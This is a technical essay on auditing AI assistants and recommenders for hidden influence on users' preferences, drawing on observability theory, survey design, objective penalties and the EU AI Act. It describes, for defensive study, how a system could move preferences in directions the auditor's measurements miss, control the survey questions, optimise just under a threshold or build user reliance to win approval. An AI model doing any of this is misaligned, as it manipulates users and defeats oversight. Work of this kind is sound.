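Recovering only the quantities that matter can take far fewer measurements than recovering all of them. For the chemical networks of living cells, Montanari and colleagues calculate that recovering the level of every substance requires measuring 8% to 16% of them. If only a randomly chosen 1% of the substances matter, measuring 0.17% to 0.24% of all substances is enough. That is about one measurement for every five substances that matter, because each measurement also gives information about other substances that affect the measured one.

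The condition assumes that the auditor knows the effect of every influence or that influence has stopped, so this saving is not guaranteed in full under an influence limit. Darouach's stricter version extends the observability matrix with columns for the effects of all the unknown influences over n steps, and extends F with zeros in those columns. Adding the extended rows of F to the extended matrix must still leave its rank unchanged. The test comes from a continuous-time model, but it also applies to the model here because it uses the same step-by-step equations. In Darouach's example where both measurements stay at zero while all three state variables fade together, the three always move by equal amounts, so the auditor cannot recover any of them alone but can recover the difference between any two.

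For some purposes, a hidden deviation in the protected combinations is acceptable if it dies out. Darouach also has a test for this, and *On the existence of strong functional observer* (Di Loreto and Ébérard, 2025) gives conditions under which an estimate of a chosen combination converges to its true value for any starting state and any influence.

An assistant that can write any text may be able to hold a person at any deviation that this week's answers don't show. If it can, the rows of F must be combinations of the rows of C, so each round of questions has to cover the protected combinations directly, with at least one channel for each independent one. The cell networks needed far fewer measurements than targets, which isn't possible here. But the designer only has to cover the protected preferences, so with 50 preferences in the model and 5 on the protected list, the minimum is 5 channels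 instead of 50.

The drawback is that the limit no longer bounds the overall distance from the baseline. A person's unlisted preferences can change by any amount, and they may later affect listed ones. For example, trust in R might collapse this year and lower trust in P next year, and the survey would show the change only then.

### The search for the smallest set

With N candidate channels there are about 2ᴺ sets to test, as *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) points out, so thirty candidate questions give about a billion sets. Zhang, Fernando and Darouach (2023), in *Functional Observability, Structural Functional Observability and Optimal Sensor Placement*, prove that picking the fewest channels from a given list to achieve functional observability is NP-hard. No known method always solves such a problem in a time that grows only moderately with its size, and one that did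 would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody can yet solve that quickly.

Montanari and colleagues trace the difficulty to set cover, a well-known hard problem. Under their assumptions, each possible measurement covers the targets that influence it, directly or through other variables, and the task is to cover all the targets with as few measurements as possible. The usual approximation is greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the measurement that covers the most uncovered targets until every target is covered.

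Greedy selection can choose more questions than necessary, even in small cases. Suppose six attitudes need protection. One question covers attitudes 1, 2, 4 and 5, a second covers 1, 2 and 3, and a third covers 4, 5 and 6. The greedy rule takes the first question because it covers the most attitudes, and then needs both of the others, although the second and third alone would have been enough. For problems of this kind, known as set cover, the greedy rule never needs more than 1 + ln r times the smallest possible number of questions, where r is the number of attitudes. For twenty attitudes, that limit is about four times the smallest number.

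This guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a channel adds less when more channels are already in place. Many sensible measures of progress lack this property. Suppose the designer wants to recover trust in P and can choose between the index and a question about Q, which determine trust in P only when used together. A greedy search that counts recovered preferences would score each channel at zero and could pass over both. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by constructing measures that do have diminishing returns. The smallest eigenvalue of the observability Gramian, which showed how visible the least visible change is, also lacks diminishing returns. With separate questions about three unconnected sources, it stays at zero until the third question is added.

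Continuing influence makes the search even harder. *Minimal Sensor Placement for Generic State and Unknown Input Observability* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines how to find the fewest sensors, each measuring one variable, that reveal both the state and the unknown inputs, given only which variables affect which. This problem is NP-hard, although a computer can find the smallest set quickly when the inputs are known. Even guaranteeing an answer within a factor of about log n of the smallest is hard. When each unknown input acts on one variable, a computer can quickly calculate upper and lower bounds on the smallest number of sensors that differ by at most the number of unknown inputs. For an assistant with four such influences, the designer would know the smallest number of channels to within four.

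These results matter less for short lists. An auditor who can ask at most five of thirty questions has about 174,000 sets to consider, and a computer can test them all. When the list is too long to test every set, the number of measurements allowed is still usually fixed. *Efficient constrained sensor placement for observability of linear systems via greedy algorithms* (Dey, Balachandran and Chatterjee, 2017) uses greedy selection to make as many variables as possible observable with a given number of sensors. Most designers will find it harder to get a trustworthy A and B to run the tests on than to choose the set.

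### When only the pattern of influences is known

A designer may know that a taste for short videos affects the wish to read without knowing how strongly. *Structural, Dynamical and Symbolic Observability* (2018) describes a method, proposed by Liu, Slotine and Barabási in 2013, that needs only a diagram of which variables affect which. The method divides the variables into groups whose members all affect one another, directly or indirectly. Some groups affect nothing outside themselves. Measurements outside such a group can't detect changes within it, so the designer has to measure at least one variable in each of these groups.

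For the viewer, the taste for videos and the wish to read are separate groups. The wish to read affects nothing else, so it has to be measured directly, and clicks don't do that, however many are recorded. If a weekly question about reading replaced the clicks, C would be (0, 1) and CA would be (−0.3, 0.9), so both preferences would be observable. This set of measurements also passes the test for strong observability, because the determinant of M(s) is −0.3 for every s.

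However, the question is less sensitive to the taste for videos, which the auditor has to infer from changes in the wish to read. Even if the answer stays within ε of its baseline, rapidly alternating pushes could move the taste for videos by up to 6.3ε. Recording clicks as well avoids this problem.

The method is more reliable when it rejects a set of measurements than when it approves one. According to *Observability of Nonlinear Complex Networks in the Presence of Symmetries* (2013), the measurements the method selects are necessary in any linear or nonlinear system. They may not be sufficient. *Structural, Dynamical and Symbolic Observability* cites work showing that the method underestimates how many variables need measuring. In an extreme case from *Observability of dynamical networks from graphic and symbolic approaches* (2019), networks of a standard chaotic system need a measurement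 at every node when the nodes are linked through one particular variable.

Montanari and colleagues offer a version for protected preferences only. It requires a path from each of these preferences to some measurement, plus a condition that rules out too many variables sharing too few routes. Zhang and colleagues found a counterexample with seven variables and one sensor. Five of the variables pass the test, but direct calculation shows that two of those five cannot be recovered. Zhang and colleagues also prove that paths alone are enough if every variable affects its own next value. Preferences that persist from week to week meet this condition.

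Even then, the result holds only for almost all values of the numbers in the model, and the exceptions can matter. For example, both of the newsreader's trusts persist and have a path to the index, so the index passes the path test. But if the two trusts fade at the same rate, the index never shows the difference between them. The path test also does not cover continuing influence, for which each influence needs a separate path to a channel.

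Zhang and colleagues show that adding a connection can make a measurement less informative. If answers about P also depend on the reader's mood, a question that used to measure trust in P may now measure only a mixture of trust and mood.

### Choosing against the worst influence

When the budget does not allow a channel for every protected preference, the designer can choose the set that minimizes the harm from the most damaging influence still available to the system. Engineers treat this as a game. In *A Zero-Sum Game Framework for Optimal Sensor Placement* (Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira, 2022), a defender places one sensor on a network and an attacker disturbs one node. The attacker tries to do as much damage as possible to a protected node without moving the sensor's reading past a threshold. Because the strengths of the connections are uncertain, the paper scores each pairing of sensor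 position and attacked node by the level of damage exceeded in at most a set share of cases.

The paper's example has ten nodes, and the sensor can go on any of the nine unprotected ones. In seven of these positions, some attack can do unlimited damage. The other two limit the damage because, from every point of attack, a disturbance reaches the sensor in no more steps than it needs to reach the protected node. This condition applies to a continuous-time model, where an attacker can act in arbitrarily short bursts. In the weekly news example, if evidence arrives one survey late, the worst case is larger but still finite.

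When the set share is 8%, the defender should always use the same position. At 15%, neither position is best against every attack, and the defender does best by choosing between them at random, with probabilities of about 95% and 5%. Based on the scores that Nguyen and colleagues report, randomising lowers the worst case only from 1.4856 to about 1.4843, so it is hardly worthwhile.

Random choice helps much more when every fixed choice leaves something unmeasured. Suppose the auditor may ask the newsreader only two questions a week and wants to protect trust in P, Q and R. If the auditor always asks about P and Q, the assistant can change trust in R without limit. If the auditor draws two sources at random each week, each source comes up in two weeks out of three on average. A year of answers can reveal a steady change in trust as small as 0.42 in any one source, compared with 0.35 if the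 auditor asked about all three every week. The assistant must not know the draw in advance, or it could time its influence around the questions.

Planning for the worst influence may be overcautious, but designers rarely know in advance which hidden changes will raise the system's score.

### The baseline and the preferences nobody listed

The tests assume that the baseline is known. The most direct way for the designer to estimate it is to assign a comparison group at random to the comparison policy. This group needs to answer the same questions on the same schedule as the system's users, and it should have little contact with them because influence can spread from one person to another. A company that plans to offer its assistant to everybody can still withhold it from a small group for some months, then replace that group with another.

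A comparison group gives a much better estimate of the average baseline than of any one person's. Suppose that people's preferences change naturally over a year by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 400 people in the group, the error in the average change is about 0.025, but the natural change of a particular user is still uncertain by 0.5. Even if the survey answers contained no errors, a limit of 0.5 on each person's deviation from the average would wrongly flag about a third of users whom the system had never influenced. A designer can reduce these false flags only by predicting individual changes, for example from age or earlier answers, or by setting a looser limit for individuals than for the average.

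No calculation can find a preference that is missing from the model. To look for one, the designer can give a much longer survey to a small random sample of users and of the comparison group, covering many subjects and letting people describe changes in their own words. A single survey needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations on one question. With 60 questions, and a correction that keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%, it needs about 870 in each group. Most users never see the long survey, since the sample can be small compared with the number of users. If the survey shows a difference that the designer didn't predict from the regular channels, the designer adds the preference to the model and reruns the tests.

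Delayed follow-ups can separate lasting changes from momentary ones, and they can also reach people who have stopped using the system. For these people, nothing is cancelling the later effects of earlier influence, so ordinary observability is enough to detect that influence. People who stop may differ from those who continue, so their answers are better evidence that a hidden direction exists than of how many users moved along it.

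The system under test should have no part in choosing the questions, their wording or their timing. If it does, it also controls C. For example, an assistant that had raised a person's trust in P and lowered their trust in Q could ask only about "the news in general", and honest answers would not reveal either change. The same caution applies to a company that decides which survey results count as evidence of influence. An outside auditor could draw the questions at random from a large pool and publish them after use, so that others could check their quality without giving advance notice.

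### Privacy, burden and misuse

Measurements that reveal more about a person's preferences are better for an influence limit but also more intrusive. Zhang and colleagues note that privacy research uses the functional observability condition in reverse: someone who sees the measurements cannot infer the starting value of a combination exactly when that combination is not functionally observable. Measuring only the index keeps the newsreader's preference between P and Q private, which may matter if the sources have opposite politics, but for the same reason it hides the assistant's influence on that preference.

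When a single recipient gets exact data, a preference is therefore either checkable or private, but not both. The designer can reduce this conflict by asking only about protected combinations and by giving individual answers to an auditor who reports only whether the limit holds. The designer can also add random noise to each answer. If the noise doubles the total error, the smallest detectable change also doubles, unless data is collected for four times as many weeks.

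More questions also take more of respondents' time. A two-minute weekly survey adds up to almost two hours a year, and the people who stop answering may be the ones the system has affected most, or least. Surveying a random sample spreads the burden but weakens the protection, because the auditor can't use it to enforce a limit for people outside the sample. If an assistant targets 2% of its users, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 targeted users. That is enough to show that something is wrong if the auditor looks for unusual individuals as well as averages.

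The comparison group lets an auditor subtract a fixed effect of the surveys, but the surveys still affect the people who take them. Asking readers whether they have lost faith in Q may cause them to doubt it. The designer therefore has to count this influence as a drawback, and a set with fewer questions may be better even if it detects less.

Detailed answers can also make influence easier. Concealing a change in the index required pushes matched to the reader's current trust in Q, and a survey that asks about Q measures that trust. If answers from the longer survey reached the assistant, it could use them to keep the regular index at its baseline. Training on the answers has a similar effect because it reinforces whatever behaviour produces good answers. The survey data should therefore stay out of the system's training, its memory of the user and the conversation itself. Storing the data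 separately is not enough if the assistant can read the answers on the user's screen or ask the user for them.

### Product changes and signs of failure

A change to the product can add a column to B. When the assistant had a fixed number of slots for stories, it could only transfer trust between P and Q, and one index was enough to reveal every transfer as long as trust in the two sources faded at different rates. If an update lets the assistant write summaries that praise or criticise each source separately, it can influence trust in P and Q independently, and the same index can no longer reveal all of its influence, even if the wording and the readers stay the same.

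Some systems switch between versions or modes. *Minimum Structural Sensor Placement for Switched Linear Time-Invariant Systems and Unknown Inputs* (2021) finds that if a sequence of modes makes such a system's state structurally observable, it remains so when the modes are reordered. A designer might then rely on one version of a product to reveal changes that another version hid. But the influence would stay hidden until the second version arrived, so a limit that must hold at all times needs measurement channels that work for each version separately.

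Individual measurements also fail, for instance when people learn to give the expected answer. One safeguard is to choose two sets of measurements that have none in common, each sufficient on its own. *Minimum Sensor Placement for Robust Observability of Structured Complex Networks* (2015) describes this approach for sensors. Using two sets usually takes more measurements than the minimum, but a single failure cannot disable both.

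Between updates, the designer can watch for signs that the current set has stopped working:

| Sign | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| A strong argument, shown to a random subgroup, doesn't change the answers | The questions are too insensitive |
| The longer survey finds a difference that the regular channels didn't predict | A protected preference has no channel |
| Answers move away from the baseline after people stop using the system | Continuing influence was cancelling the evidence of a change |
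| Many people's measured deviations lie just below the threshold | The system has learned to optimise against the limit |
| The system's outputs change greatly and the measurements stay the same | A new influence acts in a hidden direction |
| Answers predict choices outside the product less well for users than for the comparison group | The system affects the answers more than the preferences behind them, or the reverse |
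| Users and the comparison group drop out of the surveys at different rates | The baseline no longer fits the people who remain |

The third sign appeared in the example with unequal fading rates, where the index rose once the assistant stopped influencing the reader. Every sign also has innocent explanations. Someone may stop using an assistant after changing their mind for unrelated reasons, and a large change in outputs may only be a change in spelling. A sign is a reason to run the longer survey again, with questions about whatever the new outputs promote. If that survey reveals a hidden direction, the designer can add a question whose answers change along it. For some directions there will be no such question, or none that people are willing to answer, and the designer then has to protect people by restricting what the system can do.

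## Restricting the system where measurement falls short

If no survey question responds to a hidden direction, a designer can still protect people by preventing the system from moving their preferences in that direction. In the linear model, this restriction removes columns from B, whereas better measurement adds rows to C. Either change can eliminate the overlap between the directions the system can reach and those the measurements don't detect.

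### Removing a kind of influence

In the earlier news example, the company could forbid its assistant to comment on individual sources. The assistant could then only praise or criticise the press in general, and the index would reveal every deviation it could cause.

A milder rule, under which the assistant may recommend either source but criticise neither, also works if the assistant can then only raise trust in each source. Neither p nor q can then fall below zero, so the distance from the baseline, √(p² + q²), is at most p + q, the change in the index. The assistant loses only the ability to raise trust in one source while lowering trust in the other.

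Whether either rule works depends on how readers respond. If praise for P makes readers think less of Q, the second rule fails even though the assistant obeys it. Blocking direct influence may also not be enough. To keep the recommender from influencing the viewer's wish to read, a designer has to stop it from changing the viewer's taste for short videos, or break the link between that taste and the wish to read.

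If a system writes free text, it is hard to tell which columns a rule removes. An auditor can easily check a log for a banned topic, but text on one topic can change preferences about another. For example, a message about military service changed opinions on gun control.

### Limiting the size of each influence

A cap on nudges leaves a direction reachable but limits how far the system can move a person along it. If a deviation keeps a fraction a of its size each week, and no weekly nudge is larger than v_max, then

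largest possible deviation = v_max / (1 − a)

This gives 1 for each of the newsreader's two trusts, which results in the distance of 1.41 found earlier. To keep the distance below 1, the company would have to cap each nudge at 0.07.

| Share of a deviation kept each week | Largest deviation after a year, in weekly nudges | Largest deviation ever, in weekly nudges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
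| 0.98 | 33 | 50 |
| 1 | 52 | No limit |

The formula requires the fading factor of the hidden direction, which can't be estimated from the monitored channel. A designer who assumes 0.9 when the true value is 0.98 will eventually allow five times the intended change. Without a separate study of how long such changes last, the safe choice is to assume a high value, meaning slow fading.

People can also restrict a system's influence themselves. In the model in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), a recommendation moves a user's opinion much as it does in the model by Lanzetti and colleagues, but it has a direct effect only if the user clicks on it.

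A "reactive" user divides their probability of clicking by a fixed factor whenever their opinion has drifted too far from their initial one. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the recommendations and the opinions of the user's friends are far enough from that initial opinion, this probability falls to zero in the long run. The recommendations then no longer affect the user directly, but friends who still click can pass the influence on. The user also gives up the content and has to know how far their opinion has drifted. The choice blindness experiments make it doubtful that users can know this, since participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own.

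### Penalising predicted shifts

A designer can instead restrict a recommender through its objective. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose to estimate how a recommender would change people before anyone deploys it, and to train it to avoid changes outside a set that the designer considers safe. The estimate takes three steps:

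1. Collect records of the items that existing recommenders showed to users and the items that users chose.
2. Train a neural network to predict each user's next choice in two stages. The network estimates the user's current preferences, and a fixed formula, the choice model, turns these into a probability for each item.
3. Let the new recommender interact with the network instead of real users, add each simulated choice to the history, and record how the estimated preferences develop.

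The method treats it as safe for preferences to stay where they started or to develop as they would with a random recommender, a rough substitute for having no recommender. Carroll and colleagues call the changes that occur with a random recommender natural preference shifts. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores for the items it chooses, one based on each of the user's current preferences, their starting preferences and the preferences they would have developed naturally.

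Carroll and colleagues used simulated users so that they could compare the estimates with true preferences. An angle represents each user's preferences, and all users start near 130 degrees. Users choose more predictably near 80 and 270 degrees, which creates an incentive for a recommender to shift their preferences toward those angles. The table shows the scores when the recommenders trained directly on these users.

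| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By starting preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate value, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term value, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate value, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term value, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender drove users' preferences into one small region. Users valued what they chose there, but their choices had negative value when judged by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalty prevented most of this, but it also reduced the value of users' choices, judged by their current preferences, by 30%.

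A real designer would have only the neural network to train on. When Carroll and colleagues trained the unpenalised long-term recommender that way, the network estimated its sum at 7.17, but the true value was 3.36. The network scored it at +1.48 by natural preferences, but the true score was −1.83. For the penalised recommender, the network estimated a sum of 15.15, and the true value was 15.52. The network therefore ranked the two correctly, but it was much less accurate about the one that changed people more. Such errors are worrying, and they are also likely, because a recommender that changes people a great deal produces histories unlike those in the training data.

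The method also assumes that the designer knows the choice model, which has the same role as C in the linear model. Carroll and colleagues consider an assumption of this kind almost unavoidable. Their estimates stayed good with one slightly wrong choice model. They also found that wrong models tend to predict choices less well, so a designer can compare several models by how well they predict choices. But this comparison cannot detect a preference that affects no choice on the platform, such as a wish for expensive pans that a viewer picks up from cookery videos.

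The penalty wouldn't cover that wish either. It depends on how much the value of the chosen items differs between the actual and the safe preferences, so a change in preferences that doesn't affect the value of those items adds nothing to the penalty.

### Removing the incentive to change preferences

A system might still change preferences that its objective ignores if this raised its reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove this incentive. The designer divides the state into a "delicate" part, which is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, as preferences are, and a "robust" part, which the system may freely use. The path-specific objective then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action, so any reward the action earns by changing that part doesn't count.

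In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the objective always treats the person as standing on the path, the push earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way round.

Suppose the news assistant's score is the number of new subscriptions to P, and readers subscribe if they trust P and know the price. If trust is treated as the delicate part, the assistant gains from telling readers the price but not from raising their trust, so it has no reason to lower trust in Q to make room under the limit on the index. But if the score is trust in P itself, every action gets the same score, and the assistant has no reason to choose one over another.

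The designer has to list the delicate preferences, choose the default action and supply a causal model of how actions, preferences and rewards affect one another. Any preference missing from the list gets no protection. Beyond a single step, experiments can't determine the scores, because a score combines two courses of events that no real reader can live through together. In one, the assistant tells the reader the price, and in the other, the reader's trust develops as if it hadn't. A simulator can combine them if its model of the reader is right. Even if the system can't observe some delicate preferences, the designer has to know them to calculate the objective.

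The objective also does not prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues say that it makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to make it worse. They consider proving stability an open problem. In the recommender simulation by Krueger and colleagues, where users become more interested in whatever they see, the objective slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. If the content that interests someone most would also radicalise them, a recommender will select it even with no incentive to radicalise.

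The objective also doesn't stop a system from using changes that have already happened. When the agent in the ice cream example takes a random action one time in ten, it sometimes pushes the person by accident and then takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to the world as it is. A recommender would likewise cater to any tastes it had accidentally created.

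Limiting the system's horizon is a simpler way to weaken the incentive, but it has the same gap. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender that pursued only immediate value still moved users toward the same region, though less strongly. Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each learner to a different group of users at every step, so it couldn't benefit later from its own influence. When Farquhar and colleagues tested this, switching groups slowed learning at first, and preferences drifted less. Later it made the recommendations more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more.

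### Advice that builds reliance

Some restrictions limit how a system may act, for example by allowing it only to give advice. Oberman (2026) argues in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that this protects people less than it seems to, because they may come to rely on the advice. Someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may stop checking them, and a year later be unable to find the way alone. The driver's goals have not changed, so the loss would not count against a limit on changes in preferences.

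Let r(t) be the person's reliance, the share of decisions in which the person does what the message recommends. The first equation describes what happens next:

next state = result of the person's own choice, with probability 1 − r(t)

next state = result of following the message, with probability r(t)

The second equation describes how reliance changes:

r(t+1) = (1 − f) r(t) + g(m) (1 − r(t))

Here f is the share of reliance that fades at each round, and g(m) is how strongly message m builds reliance. If every message has g = 0.1 and f is 0.05, reliance approaches 0.1/0.15, or two-thirds.

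Suppose an auditor measures how much each message changes the probabilities of the person's next action, compared with what the person would do alone. This displacement can't exceed r(t), because the person ignores the message with probability 1 − r(t). A rule that allows displacement up to the current r(t) therefore never flags a message. A fixed threshold can also miss growing reliance, because a message can recommend exactly what the person would have done anyway, with zero displacement, and still flatter or reassure them enough that they rely more on the next one.

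A bound that an auditor certifies once, at launch, fails because r changes afterwards. Oberman assumes that the advisor earns the user's approval, and that people who rely on it more also approve of it more. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it costs some approval now and brings more in every later round. Whether this pays depends on γ, the value to the advisor of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. Suppose that the message costs 0.1, each unit of reliance adds one unit of approval per round, g is 0.1, and reliance does not fade. The best strategy for an advisor that starts with no reliance is then:

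| γ | Rounds spent building reliance | Final reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 44 | 0.99 |

The certificate at launch would be the same in all four rows. Oberman measures the person's loss by the value the person can still guarantee whatever the advisor says. In the paper's simplest example, the share of value lost equals r. So a bound that uses only the certified level, and not the advisor's horizon, cannot rule out an almost total loss.

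One alternative is to cap r at some r_max, whatever happens in the conversations. If each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the person, they lose at most r_max/(1 − γ)² in value. With γ = 0.95, the total at stake is 20, and a cap of 0.01 limits the loss to 4. With a cap of 0.05 or more, the bound is at least 20, so it isn't useful. Enforcing a cap also requires measuring reliance.

A cap on reliance does not reverse what the advisor has already done. Suppose one bad outcome is permanent, and the advisor steers the person toward it in every round. With reliance at a cap of 0.05, the person has only a 7% chance of avoiding that outcome for 52 rounds. The advisor also still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

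The other alternative is to reset reliance regularly by erasing the assistant's memory, so that the gains from building reliance don't have time to exceed the initial loss. In Oberman's example, γ is 0.95, a reliance-building message still brings an immediate loss of 0.1, and g is 0.01. In a session of fifteen rounds, sending such a message in the first round adds 0.01 to the approval in each of the other fourteen. After discounting, this gain is worth 0.097, which is less than the loss. With sixteen rounds, it is worth 0.102, so sending the message becomes the better strategy. Without resets, the advisor would build reliance for 64 rounds, until r reached 0.47.

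Going from fifteen rounds to sixteen changes the incentive abruptly but the outcome only slightly, because the advisor then sends one such message and raises r by 0.01. Stronger messages can build a lot of reliance within one session, and people who trust the assistant from the start can rely on it heavily after every reset. Neither a reset nor the cap undoes past steering.

A larger doubt is whether erasing an assistant's memory resets the person's habits at all. In the model, reliance returns to a fixed level between sessions. If reliance instead faded by a tenth each week, it would take 22 weeks without the assistant to fall to a tenth of its starting level.

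Oberman's results are mathematical, include no data about people, and leave changes in what people want to future work. Reliance still affects how strict a limit on such changes needs to be. If readers who rely on an assistant are more easily swayed by its opinions of P and Q, the entries of B grow over time, and a cap on nudges that was strict enough at launch becomes too loose.

### Rules about technique

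Lawmakers have tried to avoid some of these modelling problems by banning certain ways of influencing people. The best-known ban is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. The first is that somebody markets or uses an AI system. The table compares the other three with an influence limit.

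| Condition | What somebody has to show | Counterpart in an influence limit |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | None, because the limit covers all influence |
| Distortion | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by impairing people's ability to make informed decisions, so that they decide as they otherwise would not have | Deviation from a baseline |
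| Harm | The system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | None, because the limit also counts harmless changes |

Reasonably likely harm is enough, so nobody has to measure actual harm. But the harm has to be significant, and Recital 29 of the Act gives physical health, psychological health and financial interests as the main examples. A large change in what somebody wants is therefore not enough by itself. The condition on distortion also involves a baseline, which is what people would otherwise have decided.

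According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the draft guidelines on the ban don't require that any human intended to deceive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers also widened the original proposal to include distortion that is merely an effect of the system. Both points matter because an optimiser may find a manipulative technique that nobody asked for.

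The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* call for a company that offers a chatbot to take suitable measures before release, including safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, and transparency and control for users. Developers may experiment with manipulative techniques before a product reaches the market, but this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. This limit affects anyone who wants to estimate B by pushing real users and measuring the result.

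Such a rule has the advantage that an auditor can find some banned techniques in the system's outputs. One example in the guidelines, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, is text or images that a video shows too briefly for viewers to notice. An auditor can find these in the video file whatever viewers say in surveys. But a system can also influence people without using a banned technique. An assistant that selects true stories favourable to P and unfavourable to Q may move a reader a long way in the hidden direction without deceiving anyone or causing significant harm.

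A year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement under it. It is therefore uncertain how authorities will determine what counts as manipulative, or what someone would otherwise have decided.

### What restrictions cost

All of these restrictions except the ban on techniques affect welcome influence as much as unwelcome influence. Suppose that a pupil's new interest in mathematics fades by a tenth each week. If a tutoring program's nudges were capped at 0.07, the limit that keeps the newsreader within one unit of the baseline, the program could never raise that interest by more than 0.7. The method of Carroll and colleagues would penalise the program for the new interest, because the interest departs from both of the courses that count as safe. A path-specific objective with interests in its delicate part would give the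 program no credit for the new interest. Regular resets would erase the program's record of which exercises the pupil found difficult.

Oberman accepts that caps and resets have such costs, but gives a reason for restricting even a helpful advisor. If an advisor always recommends what the person would have chosen, the person loses nothing in practice. But they may still rely on it so heavily that they would be unable to resist if the advice changed. How much this should count depends on how likely the advice is to change, for example after an update or a sale of the company.

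A designer can preserve more of a system's usefulness by restricting only what the measurements can't show. The assistant that can only nudge both trusts together may use its full 0.1 a week, because any resulting deviation shows up in the index. A cap on separate nudges has to be low enough for the worst combination, so it also weakens harmless combinations. For the tutoring program, the designer could ask pupils directly about their interest in mathematics and let the program raise it, but bar the program from subjects that no survey covers, such as friendships. But the program then couldn't help a pupil who wants to talk about a quarrel with a friend, and extra hours of mathematics could still leave the pupil with less time for friends.
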